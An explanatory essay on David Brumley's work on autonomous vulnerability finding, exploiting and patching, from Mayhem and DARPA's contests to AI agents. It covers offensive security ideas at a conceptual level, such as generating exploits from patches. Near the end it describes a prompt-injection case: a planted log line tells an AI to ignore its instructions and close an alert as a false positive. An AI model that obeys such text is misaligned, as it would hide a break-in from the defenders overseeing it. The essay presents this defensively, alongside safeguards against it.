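# David Brumley on autonomous hacking and defense at machine speed

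## Who David Brumley is and what Mayhem showed

David Brumley is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who builds machines that, without human help, find flaws in software, prove that an attacker could use them, and repair them. The best known, Mayhem, won a contest held in August 2016 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Brumley argues that computers will hack at a speed and scale people cannot match, so defenders should automate before attackers do. But he says nobody should trust an automated finding or repair until a test has confirmed it. In his 2018 conference talk *The Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, he called for "a fully autonomous world for software security". Whether he is right depends on unsettled questions, including whether finding flaws first helps when repairs lag, how much people can safely leave to machines, and how dangerous offensive AI already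 is.

### From Stanford to Bugcrowd

Brumley came to the subject by cleaning up after break-ins. He was a computer security officer at Stanford University from 1998 to 2002, according to AI Engineer's *David Brumley*, a conference biography. In *From Research to Reality*, a podcast interview, he told Brett about a hacker who had found a zero-day (a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed) and used it to get into systems across the university. Brumley had to switch off one of those systems, google.stanford.edu. Attackers kept winning even though defenders had the code, the people and the resources. He decided to try to teach computers to do what the best hackers do, so that defenders could find the same flaws first.

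Brumley earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2008 and became a professor there. He also directed the university's security institute, CyLab, and founded picoCTF, a contest that introduces students to hacking through increasingly difficult exercises. Around 2010, his group published a paper on software that produced working attacks on ordinary programs. The founder of a security company ridiculed the paper for months. Brumley told Brett that the critic's points were true and that the group had known about those limits all along.

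In 2012 he founded ForAllSecure with two other Carnegie Mellon alumni, Thanassis Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Much of the early interest came from military buyers who wanted offensive tools, a business Brumley says he did not want. The company did win a $45 million Pentagon contract to look for bugs in the military's own software, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. It later renamed itself Mayhem Security, and on November 4, 2025, Bugcrowd (2025) announced that it had bought the firm. Bugcrowd sells security testing by a large pool of outside hackers, and Brumley became its chief AI and science officer. He also co-created ExploitBench, a test of how well AI models can attack a browser component.

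Brumley has a commercial interest in his argument. Bugcrowd sells security testing, and CyberScoop lists reinforcement learning environments among Mayhem's products. These are automatically scored practice tasks that AI companies use to train their models. His own accounts are therefore good evidence of his views but weaker evidence for the facts he cites.

### How a machine looks for a flaw

Suppose a library uses a small program to print book labels. The program reads a number and a title, and sets aside memory for 20 characters of the title. It cuts longer titles short, except in a forgotten test mode. That mode switches on when (3 × the number) + 7 equals 3,000,004. In test mode the program copies the whole title, and everything past the twentieth character spills into neighboring memory, where the computer keeps the address of the instructions it will run next.

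That is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not. An exploit is an input or program that turns the flaw into a working attack. Here, it is a request with the right number and a long title that ends in an address the attacker chose. A patch changes the program to fix the flaw, for instance by cutting long titles in test mode too.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer would try long titles almost at once. But if the number can take any of 4.3 billion values, blind guessing may take a very long time to find the only one that opens test mode. Symbolic execution treats the number as an unknown, *n*. It follows the program to the branch, records the condition 3*n* + 7 = 3,000,004, and passes that to a solver, which returns 999,999. In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019),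 Brumley compared symbolic execution to the turtle in a race against fast fuzzers, slow but methodical.

Exploring a program methodically can take a great deal of computation, because each branch can double the number of paths to examine. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014), which Brumley co-wrote, illustrates this with a seven-line program that counts the letter B in a 100-character input and fails if there are exactly 75. The program has 2^100 possible paths, and about 2^78 of them reach the failure, so a path picked at random has roughly one chance in four million of reaching it. Mayhem and three other tools each failed to find the bug in an hour. The paper's remedy, veritesting, combines both sides of a simple branch into one formula instead of following them separately. This produces far fewer formulas, though they are harder to solve,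 and the improved system found the bug in 47 seconds.

### Every program in Debian

Brumley's group set out to test all of the tens of thousands of programs that come with Debian, a free operating system. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) reports that Mayhem examined 37,391 programs for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 new bugs and 250 exploits that gave an attacker a shell, a prompt for running commands. He puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. For comparison, he notes that a hacker called Loki earned $145,000 at the 2016 Pwn2Own contest for three exploits against the browsers Chrome, Edge and Safari.

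Brumley also says that the Debian work took three years of processor time, or about 42 minutes per program. His figures are not quite consistent with one another. The 2014 paper reports smaller totals of 33,248 programs, 11,687 distinct bugs and 152 confirmed exploits. Its price of 28 cents per bug is an estimate of what the run would have cost on Amazon's rented computers, since Avgerinos and colleagues used a private cluster. At that price the 11,687 bugs cost about $3,270, or $21.50 for each of the 152 exploits. Brumley therefore seems to have combined the smaller run's prices with a larger run's counts, though testing was very cheap on either set of numbers.

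The comparison with Loki is much looser. A browser exploit comes out about 2,300 times as expensive as one of Mayhem's, but the Loki figure is prize money, the Mayhem figure is computing cost, and Loki's targets were much harder. Loki broke into fully updated browsers on which their makers had spent a great deal of money. Mayhem took whatever programs Debian contained, including small utilities that perhaps nobody had ever tried to attack. Rebert (2013) answered questions on a security mailing list about an earlier batch of 23,000 programs and confirmed that most of the bugs had no security implications. He added that Mayhem had not tested input arriving over a network, which ruled out the usual way of attacking a computer remotely. A shell is also of little use to someone who can already run commands on the machine, unless the exploited program runs with higher privileges than theirs.

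The study is good evidence that a machine can work through neglected software for very little money, and Debian's maintainers adopted 162 fixes from it. But it doesn't provide any evidence that Mayhem could have done Loki's job, however much was spent.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's contest was a harder test because the machines had opponents. The agency wanted cyber reasoning systems, machines that find, prove and patch vulnerabilities with no human involved. More than 100 teams entered. In a qualifying round, their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 unfamiliar programs, and seven teams advanced to the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. An air gap isolated the finalists' machines. Communications of the ACM reported that the only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs, and that the teams watched from a lounge, unable to help.

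The final ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours (Brumley writes "over 95"). The machines received 82 compiled programs without the source code, usually with about 15 in play at a time. In each round, a machine could attack its rivals' copies of a program and submit a patched replacement for its own. It could also download its rivals' patches and search them for remaining flaws. To score an attack, it needed a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that demonstrates a flaw. In the contest, the input had to either crash the rival's program with agreed values in the processor or leak four bytes from a secret page of memory.

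The organizers explain the scoring in Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*. For every program in every round they multiplied three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and reflected the worse of the program's function and performance. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival had proved the program vulnerable. Evaluation started at 1 and rose toward 2 as the machine's attacks worked against more of its six rivals. The three scores were multiplied, so a perfect round was worth 4. A machine that did nothing still earned 2, or 1 if a rival had broken its program.

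These rules explain why Mayhem sometimes left a program unpatched when it had a patch ready. The organizers did not penalize a patch for adding up to 5% to running time or memory, but they cut the score steeply beyond that. Replacing a program also took it out of service for a round, so it scored zero for that round. If nobody was attacking a program, it scored 2 a round unpatched. Patching it lost one round's score and, if the patch exceeded the 5% limit, part of the score in every later round. Under attack, an unpatched program scored only 1 a round, so a patch within the limit made up for the lost round by the next one. Brumley says that if a patch added more than 5%, Mayhem might keep the original, buggy program unless it looked as if someone was attacking it.

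He regards this as realistic, because companies also weigh a patch against what it may slow down or break. But waiting to patch was unusually safe in the contest. Rivals proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, and Price and colleagues concluded that patching only after a successful attack would have scored higher. A team that was successfully attacked lost half of that round's points for one program, and the attack was announced when the round ended. Outside a contest, a company may lose its customers' data without anyone telling it about the attack.

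To find flaws, Mayhem ran fuzzing and symbolic execution side by side and shared results between them. Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution for 33%. Brumley warns that these figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, which often reached a promising stretch of code and then handed over to the fuzzer. In the label printer example, symbolic execution would supply 999,999 and the fuzzer the long title. For defense, Mayhem added general protections to a program whether or not it had found a flaw there, and wrote specific checks around the flaws it did find. It then replayed tests generated from the original program to see whether each candidate patch had broken or slowed anything. Mayhem did not use large language models, which entered DARPA's contests only with the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025.

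DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem as the winner, and ForAllSecure took the $2 million prize. Mayhem scored 270,042 points, narrowly ahead of Xandra with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish with 254,452. In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016), a hacker who analyzed DARPA's published data, found that Mayhem had done nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too late. fuzyll also estimated that a machine that sat idle throughout would have scored about 258,500 and come third, but concedes that this may be too high because some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked on the idle machine.

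Still, Mayhem won partly because it attacked and defended well without human help while it was working properly. In rounds 7 to 22 it scored between about 2,900 and 3,200 points a round, where an idle machine would have scored 2,400 to 2,600. It finished 11,500 points ahead of what an idle machine would have scored, and gained about 9,800 of those points in these 16 rounds. Mike Walker, DARPA's program manager, was more impressed that one of the seven machines that day demonstrated a version of a notorious bug in the mail program Sendmail, which researchers had studied because automatic tools kept missing it.

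### Mayhem against people

The prize came with an invitation to that year's DEF CON Capture the Flag, where elite human teams attack each other's programs and defend their own. No machine had taken part before. Mayhem came last of 15, with 72,047 points against 113,555 for the winner, PPP, the Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley mentors. Loki's team came third. Mayhem finished only about 1,300 points behind the next team, and on two of the three days it was ahead of some human teams.

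As builder of one contestant and mentor of another, Brumley had an unusual view of both, and in 2018 he set their strengths side by side:

| Human | Machine |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Precision |
| Intuition | Brute force |
| Creativity | Scalability |

Brumley's example of precision comes from the tournament. PPP suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could keep track of a program state too complicated for a person to hold in mind. People can use intuition to pick out tricky code that deserves attention, and a machine can then apply brute force to it. Brumley gives the machine no credit for creativity. People invented timing attacks, which recover a secret from how long a computer takes to answer, whereas Mayhem could look only for the kinds of flaw people had programmed into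 it. In the Grand Challenge, those were mostly errors in how programs handle memory.

He had divided the work in much the same way before the contest. In *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*, he told Tkacik that automation would supply speed and scale, while people would supply expertise and creativity.

In 2018 Brumley concluded that human effort does not scale and that people can teach computers to hack. By his figures, a new app reached the Google and Apple stores every 13 seconds, far faster than experts could examine them. He claimed only that computers could do "at least a little bit of what Loki does", but they could then apply it to every piece of software in the world.

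## The case for automating defense before attackers automate

In ForAllSecure's *Why CGC Matters to Me*, a blog post from shortly before the Cyber Grand Challenge, Brumley wrote that if computers could find vulnerabilities automatically, "then the good guys could fix them first." He has built on the idea in later talks and in a 2026 lecture series on Bugcrowd's blog, and the full argument now runs roughly like this:

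1. People write software faster than other people can check it. Brumley's 2022 keynote *Is the Future of AppSec Human?* cites a GitHub figure of 500 developers for every security expert.
2. An attacker needs one exploitable flaw in software that is already in use, while defenders have to check all of it. In the keynote, Brumley said that the status quo therefore gave offense a "permanent advantage".
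3. AI removes the limit of expert time. A skilled team can audit only so much code, but in part 4 of the lecture series, which Bugcrowd published, Brumley points out that an attacker with an AI agent does not work on a human time budget.
4. The capability that finds and exploits flaws can also find and patch them.
5. Whoever runs an agent on a program first therefore gains the advantage, so defenders should invest now and not after the next breach.

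Much of this is uncontroversial. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert review for US decision makers, describes the same imbalance between an attacker who needs one way in and a defender who has to guard them all. The conclusion that defenders should automate first is less certain, because finding a flaw first helps only if somebody writes a fix, the software's maintainers accept it, and users install it before an attacker finds the same flaw or works it out from the patch.

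The search also has to be very thorough. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maker finds and fixes 90. If an attacker's agent has a one-in-ten chance of spotting any given flaw, the chance that it misses all ten that remain is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the maker had fixed 99, that chance would be 90%. The maker's real odds are probably better, though nobody knows by how much, because flaws that one agent missed are likely to be hard for another to find too.

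### What a patch gives away

Brumley helped show that attackers can use a patch to create an exploit. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues gave their software the unpatched and patched versions of five Microsoft programs. It produced exploits for all five, usually within a few minutes and, in the fastest case, in under 30 seconds. For some of the flaws, the researchers knew of no earlier public exploit.

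The label printer from the previous section shows why this works. An attacker who has only the original program has to discover the forgotten test mode. If the maker releases a patch that checks the length of titles in that mode, the attacker can compare the two versions, see the new check, and look for an input that would fail it. That input would probably work as an attack on any unpatched copy.

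At the time, about 24 hours passed before 80% of the computers that used Windows Update had checked for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues therefore warned that people who received a patch early could attack many of those who had not yet had the chance to download it. They suggested several remedies, including sending out encrypted patches and later broadcasting a short key so that everyone could install them at the same time. They conceded that this would not help computers that were offline when the key went out.

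Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that these were not working exploits and that the software automated only one of many steps, and only in certain cases. This is a fair criticism of the timings, because the researchers counted as an exploit any input that broke a safety rule, including one that only crashed the program, and an attacker usually needs more than a crash.

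More recent evidence suggests that the gap is still wide. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (July 2026) reports that the security firm Dream watched an attacker build a working exploit within nine hours of a critical flaw's disclosure and aim it at government customers. It also cites Verizon's finding that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before. One attack doesn't establish what is typical, but 43 days is more than 100 times as long as nine hours. A summary of a webinar with Brumley on Bugcrowd's site gives the time from disclosure to exploitation as 53 days in 2024 and 8 hours in 2026, without a source for either number.

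Brumley returned to the problem in *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017), a game-theory paper he co-wrote. It models two sides in a cyberwar that both run software with the same undiscovered flaw. In each round, a side that knows about the flaw can attack, release a patch, or keep quiet and wait. Attacking is risky because the victim may capture the exploit and use it in return. In an earlier model, the best move for whoever found the flaw first was always to attack.

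Bao and colleagues found a case in which both sides did best by patching and never attacking. Both finished patching within 10 rounds, and each would have needed 20 rounds to make an exploit from the other's patch. When the researchers slowed one side's patching to 20 rounds, the other side's best move was to attack. Both sides would attack if neither could reuse a captured exploit. In another case, the best plan was to release a patch and attack two rounds later, while a slower opponent was still installing it.

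The peaceful outcome depends on players patching faster than their opponents can learn from the patch, but Brumley and colleagues reported the opposite in 2008. The model is also simple. It covers a single flaw and two rational players who know each other's abilities, and the researchers chose the numbers to illustrate general situations. An ordinary company is in a worse position than either player because it does not use captured exploits against criminals, so it has to rely on patching quickly.

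### Equal tools and unequal jobs

Brumley's statements from 2026 are mixed on whether AI favors defenders. In part 4 of his lectures, he calls the deployment of AI "symmetric" but says the economics of finding vulnerabilities "are not changing in defenders' favor." In part 5, also on Bugcrowd's blog, he expects the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to reviewing and approving fixes, which he calls "a substantially better place to have a bottleneck." But according to Bugcrowd's webinar summary, he cites DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as evidence that AI patching lags behind AI exploitation. By this account, AI tends to make spot fixes where a human engineer would make a more systemic repair.

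These statements are consistent if attackers and defenders are equal only in their tools. An attacker is done once an exploit works, but a defender with an equally good tool still has to make sure the fix breaks nothing, get it approved, and install it on every machine that needs it.

His optimism about the new bottleneck is harder to defend. Reviewing proposed fixes is a better use of a security team's time than searching blindly for flaws. But the change makes users safer only if review is quick, because a flaw whose fix is awaiting approval is just as open to attackers as one nobody has found.

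### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used real open-source software for the AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to the contest Mayhem won. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on projects written in C and Java. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in these projects. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change to one. A patch earned 3 to 6 points, depending on how soon it arrived, and a proof of vulnerability earned 1 to 2. Patches therefore counted about three times as much as exploits, although Brumley writes that they counted equally.

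The results are in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which the agency later corrected, and CyberScoop separates the patches for real flaws by language:

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (63 in total) | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws in C | 6 | 0 |
| Real flaws in Java | 12 | 11 |

The systems together found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. DARPA at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 patched out of 54 found is 80%. At the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

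Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, so $152 is not the price of a repaired flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that at least one team patched. Even this figure is pessimistic, because it includes seven teams' duplicated work and everything they spent on flaws they never fixed.

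This only partly supports Brumley's view that AI patching lags. The systems patched four out of five of the planted flaws they found. The contest also didn't measure exploitation, since an input that crashed the program could count as a proof of vulnerability. The real flaws in C support his view better, because the systems patched none of them, though there were only six and maintainers had independently found and fixed one. The organizers checked whether a patch stopped the known proofs and kept the program working, and a spot fix can pass those checks as well as a deeper repair can.

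Brumley also credits the finalists with finding and patching real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and SQLite, a widely used database. Neither is on Zhang and colleagues' list of the projects in the final.

AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the contest probably understates how well machines can now write fixes. The larger problem is that the contest ended before Brumley's bottleneck begins, since a patch could score without a maintainer accepting it or a user installing it.

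### When fixing is the limit

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, has the best evidence on what happens after that point. Anthropic had given its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners and used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in those projects that it rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

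Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and 75 of these (14%) had been patched. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked the company to report more slowly so they had time to design fixes. If this is typical, finding more flaws adds to a backlog and does little for security until maintainers can patch them.

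The 14% figure makes the situation look worse than it was, because many reports were recent, finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic also sells a tool that proposes fixes, so it has some interest in presenting repair as the problem. But it acknowledges that even its fairly slow reporting added to the load on an overloaded system.

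Fixes came much faster where the people searching for vulnerabilities also owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Corporate customers used a less capable Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because companies were repairing their own programs, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. Brumley's advice to search first is therefore much stronger for a company with its own engineers than for the volunteer projects many companies rely on.

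Developers have since released far more fixes. Microsoft released more than 600 in July 2026, which Axios calls a record. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. This supports Brumley's argument, because it means large projects can turn AI findings into repairs at scale. It also gives users many more patches to install, and if his 2008 paper was right, attackers can use each patch to work out how to attack users who haven't installed it yet.

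### How long attackers keep the advantage

Even people who expect AI to help defenders eventually often expect it to help attackers first. Experts told Axios they expected defenders to see gains two to three years after attackers start to automate. The National Academies also expect attackers to have a near-term advantage, because of the kind of work each side does. AI can speed up reconnaissance and the search for flaws, but checking alerts and deploying patches require coordination between teams, and rushing can break systems that people depend on.

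In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a similar warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, which directly challenges the claim of symmetry. An attacker can let an agent try a thousand things and accept 999 failures, but a hospital cannot do that on its own network. However, Martin also notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

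Brumley could accept all of this and reply that a temporary disadvantage is a reason to start sooner. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, partly supports him. Schneier argues that finding flaws is even more valuable to defenders than to attackers, because a patch denies the flaw to attackers forever. If AI checks code as programmers write it, new software could reach users without any easily findable flaws. He is much less hopeful about old software, because many internet-connected devices have no security team and some cannot accept patches. He also doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, since a repair often needs wider testing and understanding.

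David Weston, who runs AI security at Microsoft, told SiliconANGLE (*Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats*, 2026) that faster patching is still a reaction and leaves attackers time to act. He would instead use the productivity engineers gain from AI to write software in languages that rule out memory errors, such as Rust, and to prove mathematically that programs cannot fail in certain ways. At Google, memory errors fell from about 75% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, and the company reported none in 5 million new lines written in safer languages.

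The result for new code is impressive, although a falling share doesn't by itself mean fewer vulnerabilities. The result also concerns memory errors, the kind of flaw that Mayhem mostly looked for in 2016. If a language makes these errors impossible, defenders don't have to find them before attackers do. But safer languages don't protect existing code until somebody rewrites it, so Brumley's approach and Weston's suit different software.

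### Unknown flaws and ordinary precautions

Brumley told Pandagle, in *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, that too many businesses only patch known vulnerabilities and spend "zero time looking for unknown zero days." He said they would have to change this to survive.

The attacks the NCSC has observed do not support this so far. In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes it as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost, which left less room for error at organizations that neglected the basics. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026), the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks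 it had seen.

Agencies can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and attacks through unknown flaws are easier to miss. The threat is also changing quickly. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in leading AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

Still, most companies run far more software than they write. A retailer that discovered a zero-day in its payroll system would normally have to wait for the vendor to fix it. Brumley's advice makes good sense for the vendor, but a retailer that takes 43 days to install critical patches would probably gain more from cutting that delay than from looking for zero-days itself.

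## How much he would leave to machines

Much of the delay in fixing software comes from people having to check and approve each repair. Brumley's statements over the past decade about which of these decisions to hand to machines come close to a single rule, that a machine may act alone where a test can confirm that it was right.

Brumley wants machines, including language models, to prove the flaws they report with a working exploit. If a machine crashes a label-printing program by sending it the number 999,999 and a long title, anyone can repeat the request and see the same crash, but somebody has to investigate a report that only says a line of code looks dangerous. Brumley told Pandagle that older scanning tools are noisy because they never prove their reports with a working exploit. In a webinar summarized by Bugcrowd, he said many people use AI to find vulnerabilities but do not validate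 them, and called the results "slop". According to AI Engineer, he wants the attacked program's behavior, not another model's opinion, to decide whether an exploit worked.

### Why he distrusted alarms

An intrusion detector watches a network for signs of a break-in, but its alarms prove much less than a crash does. Brumley explained why he would not let such systems run unattended in ForAllSecure's *Why I'm Not Sold On Machine Learning In Autonomous Security*, first published by the trade publication CSO. The article cites research from 2016, so he wrote it that year or later. He returned to the theme in September 2019 in The Security Ledger's *Security Automation is (and isn't) the Future of Infosec*.

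His main argument is statistical. Suppose 1 person in 500 has a disease, and a test catches 99% of sick people but also wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. Among 50,000 people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. So do 499 of the 49,900 healthy people. The chance that a positive result is right is therefore

99 / (99 + 499) = 16.6%

Brumley gives about 20% because he simplifies the calculation, expecting five positives in 500 tests, one of them real. There would be about six positives, five of them false.

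The problem gets much worse when intrusions are rarer. Brumley supposes that one network event in a million is a real intrusion. With the same error rates, a detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. He cites a rule of thumb that an analyst can handle 10 events an hour, so checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. For even half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in a million.

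The arithmetic is sound, but the one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and a detector can be combined with other tests. If a second, independent test with the same error rates checked every alarm, about 100 false alarms would remain, and a third would leave about one. Real tests often make the same mistakes as each other, so they would remove fewer false alarms. Still, a high false alarm rate is tolerable if something can check the alarms with little effort.

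Brumley also separates attacks from intrusions, which are attacks that succeed. Someone who scans a network or tries default passwords is attacking it, usually without success. If a detector finds five attacks and only one succeeded, he wants the security team to work on that one, so he counts a correct alarm about a failed attack as a false positive. This definition makes sense for analysts with limited time. The distinction matters less for a system that blocks traffic automatically, because blocking an attack that would have failed does almost no harm. The danger is that the system will block legitimate traffic, and a 1% error rate would block one harmless event in every hundred.

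His other objection is that attackers adapt. He cites University of Virginia researchers who in 2016 automatically disguised every malicious PDF in their sample so that it got past machine-learning detectors. In a further study, two simple changes fooled Gmail's malware filter 47% of the time. At a workshop where Brumley also spoke, Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech described how attackers can learn what traffic a detector accepts (National Academies, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, 2019). They send test packets, note which ones get through, and add noise to a real attack until it looks like the accepted traffic.

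Brumley infers from the "no free lunch" theorem that an adversary can probably defeat any learning algorithm, but these examples support that conclusion better than the theorem does. The theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, whereas a detector only has to work on real network traffic. Defenders can also retrain a detector on disguised attacks, as another speaker's group was doing. Brumley accepted that machine learning could help against unsophisticated attackers, who would not try to fool it.

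### What a crash proves

Brumley had more confidence in automatic testing of applications. He reasoned that attackers don't choose which applications a company runs, so evasion isn't an issue, and that fuzzing has "zero false positives". SC Magazine's *Bringing Autonomy to AppSec* promoted his approach on the grounds that this leads to better autonomy.

The claim is true if a positive means a failure that anyone can reproduce, but not if it means a flaw that an attacker can use. Brumley reports that Mayhem produced 2.6 million crashes in the Debian study. That is about 190 for each bug, and only about one bug in 56 gave an attacker a shell. Some of the others may have been exploitable in ways that Mayhem could not find, but many were probably harmless.

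Brumley's distinction between attacks and intrusions also applies to crashes. A crash that no attacker can use takes up an engineer's time, much as a failed attack takes up an analyst's. But crashes are easier to deal with than alarms, because a machine can group the duplicates and try to build an exploit from each crash before anyone has to look at them.

Patches are harder to check than bugs. One input is enough to prove that a bug exists, but a patch has to work for every input, and tests can cover only some of them. A patched label printer might pass 10,000 tests and still garble titles in an alphabet that nobody tried. So Brumley's rule justifies giving a machine less freedom to install patches than to look for bugs.

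He seems well aware of this. Asked what he still uses from the Cyber Grand Challenge, he told Pandagle, "Don't break stuff." He says Mayhem won because it could check its own work, while rivals released broken patches or changed code just to make a change. fuzyll's estimate that an idle machine would have come third fits this explanation, although teams lost points even for good patches. Brumley says adding AI without tests risks "running as fast as you can off the deep end", and he now considers being able to test a decision as important as being able to make it.

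### Autonomy without machine learning

Brumley could distrust machine learning and still call for full autonomy because a system is autonomous if it acts without human approval, whether or not it learned from data. Mayhem worked without human help, but it found flaws through fuzzing and symbolic execution and could check its results by running them.

He took this view to the 2019 workshop that the US National Academies held for an intelligence sponsor. The agenda, National Academies' *Workshop on the Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Cybersecurity* (2019), lists him in a March 13 session on the use of AI in cyberattacks. According to National Academies' *Wrap-Up Discussion*, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati credited him with the view that autonomy, rather than machine learning, would have the biggest impact on security. Lee recalled Brumley describing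 a more modest use for learning in the Grand Challenge, which was to help decide how teammates should spend their limited time. Brumley told the workshop that using AI to find and weaponize new vulnerabilities was still in concept and development in the United States, and probably in China and Israel too.

Even before language models, Brumley wanted limits on machines that strike back. In a 2017 interview with The Cipher Brief, he said it is hard to tell who is behind an attack, so people may not want hacking bots to be completely autonomous. A bot that blames the wrong party can do harm very quickly. He compared this to bank staff seeing a customer in a cap and dark glasses. They might be on alert, but they shouldn't treat him as a robber.

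In the same interview, he said he wanted bots to capture any new exploit an attacker used, so that the victim could use it later. A machine can run a captured exploit to test whether it works, but there is no comparable test of whom it would be right to attack.

### What language models changed

Brumley now endorses AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running commands or changing code. Their big advantage, he told Pandagle, is that people can direct them in ordinary language. Companies could always automate security work in theory, but somebody had to write and deploy a program to coordinate the steps. His employer has also launched an agent for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026).

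He has also become more positive about using AI to handle alerts. In part 5 of his lectures on Bugcrowd's blog, he recommends language models for grouping related alerts, ranking them, summarizing investigations and suppressing patterns known to be harmless. Most of these uses help a person decide, but an alert that the model wrongly suppresses may never reach anyone who could notice the mistake. Suppression is therefore hard to reconcile with his insistence on proof, unless people choose the patterns and regularly check a sample of what the model has hidden.

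Brumley still wants checks on agents because, he says, they hallucinate and will confidently take wrong or harmful actions. He calls for built-in limits and a human on the loop, meaning a person who sets limits, watches and can intervene but does not carry out each step. "Ultimately people are responsible for outcomes," he told Pandagle. People should, in his view, decide what an agent may do, and the agent should ask them before it does anything critical.

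Some flaws also require a person to say what counts as a failure. Brumley's example is an app that lets someone buy a gift and send the recipient a link to redeem it. If the link ends up on social media, anyone can claim the gift. The program does not crash, and its code may run exactly as written. Another app might deliberately let anyone redeem a link as part of a promotion.

A fuzzer cannot tell these two apps apart. A language model might guess the difference from the app's description, but Brumley wants that kind of claim tested. Once a person has written down that only the named recipient may redeem a gift, a machine can log in as a stranger, try the link and prove the flaw. This fits Brumley's wider division of labor between human creativity and automated scale.

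### Defenses that attackers can write to

AI tools also give attackers a new target. In part 5, Brumley warns that a system that reads a company's code and proposes patches has access to valuable secrets and infrastructure, and says companies should control it as they would a human contractor with the same access. The general problem predates language models. A report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarized in Schneier on Security's *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2021), found that machine-learning defenses add new attack surfaces.

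With language models, an attacker may not even need to disguise anything. Brumley imagines a line in a computer's activity log containing an instruction for the AI to ignore its other instructions and close the alert as a false positive. Attackers can often influence what a log records, for instance through the username they type at a login page. If the AI follows the planted instruction, it may dismiss evidence of the break-in it was supposed to catch.

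A human on the loop is a weak safeguard here if the same AI writes the summary that the human reads. Two stronger safeguards are tests that don't rely on the model's own report and limits on what the model can do. For example, text in a log can't make a model close an alert if the model lacks permission to do so.

### Approval at machine speed

A defense that waits for human approval may lose if attacks unfold too fast for people to decide each step. Brumley made much the same argument in the abstract of his 2018 talk, complaining that people still defended software on "human time lines". Kathleen Fisher, who moderated his session at the 2019 workshop, thought machines might have to proceed at their own pace while people shifted to overseeing them, although she expected the hardest work to take years to automate. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier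 on Security in 2025, described AI agents that already hacked at computer speed and scale.

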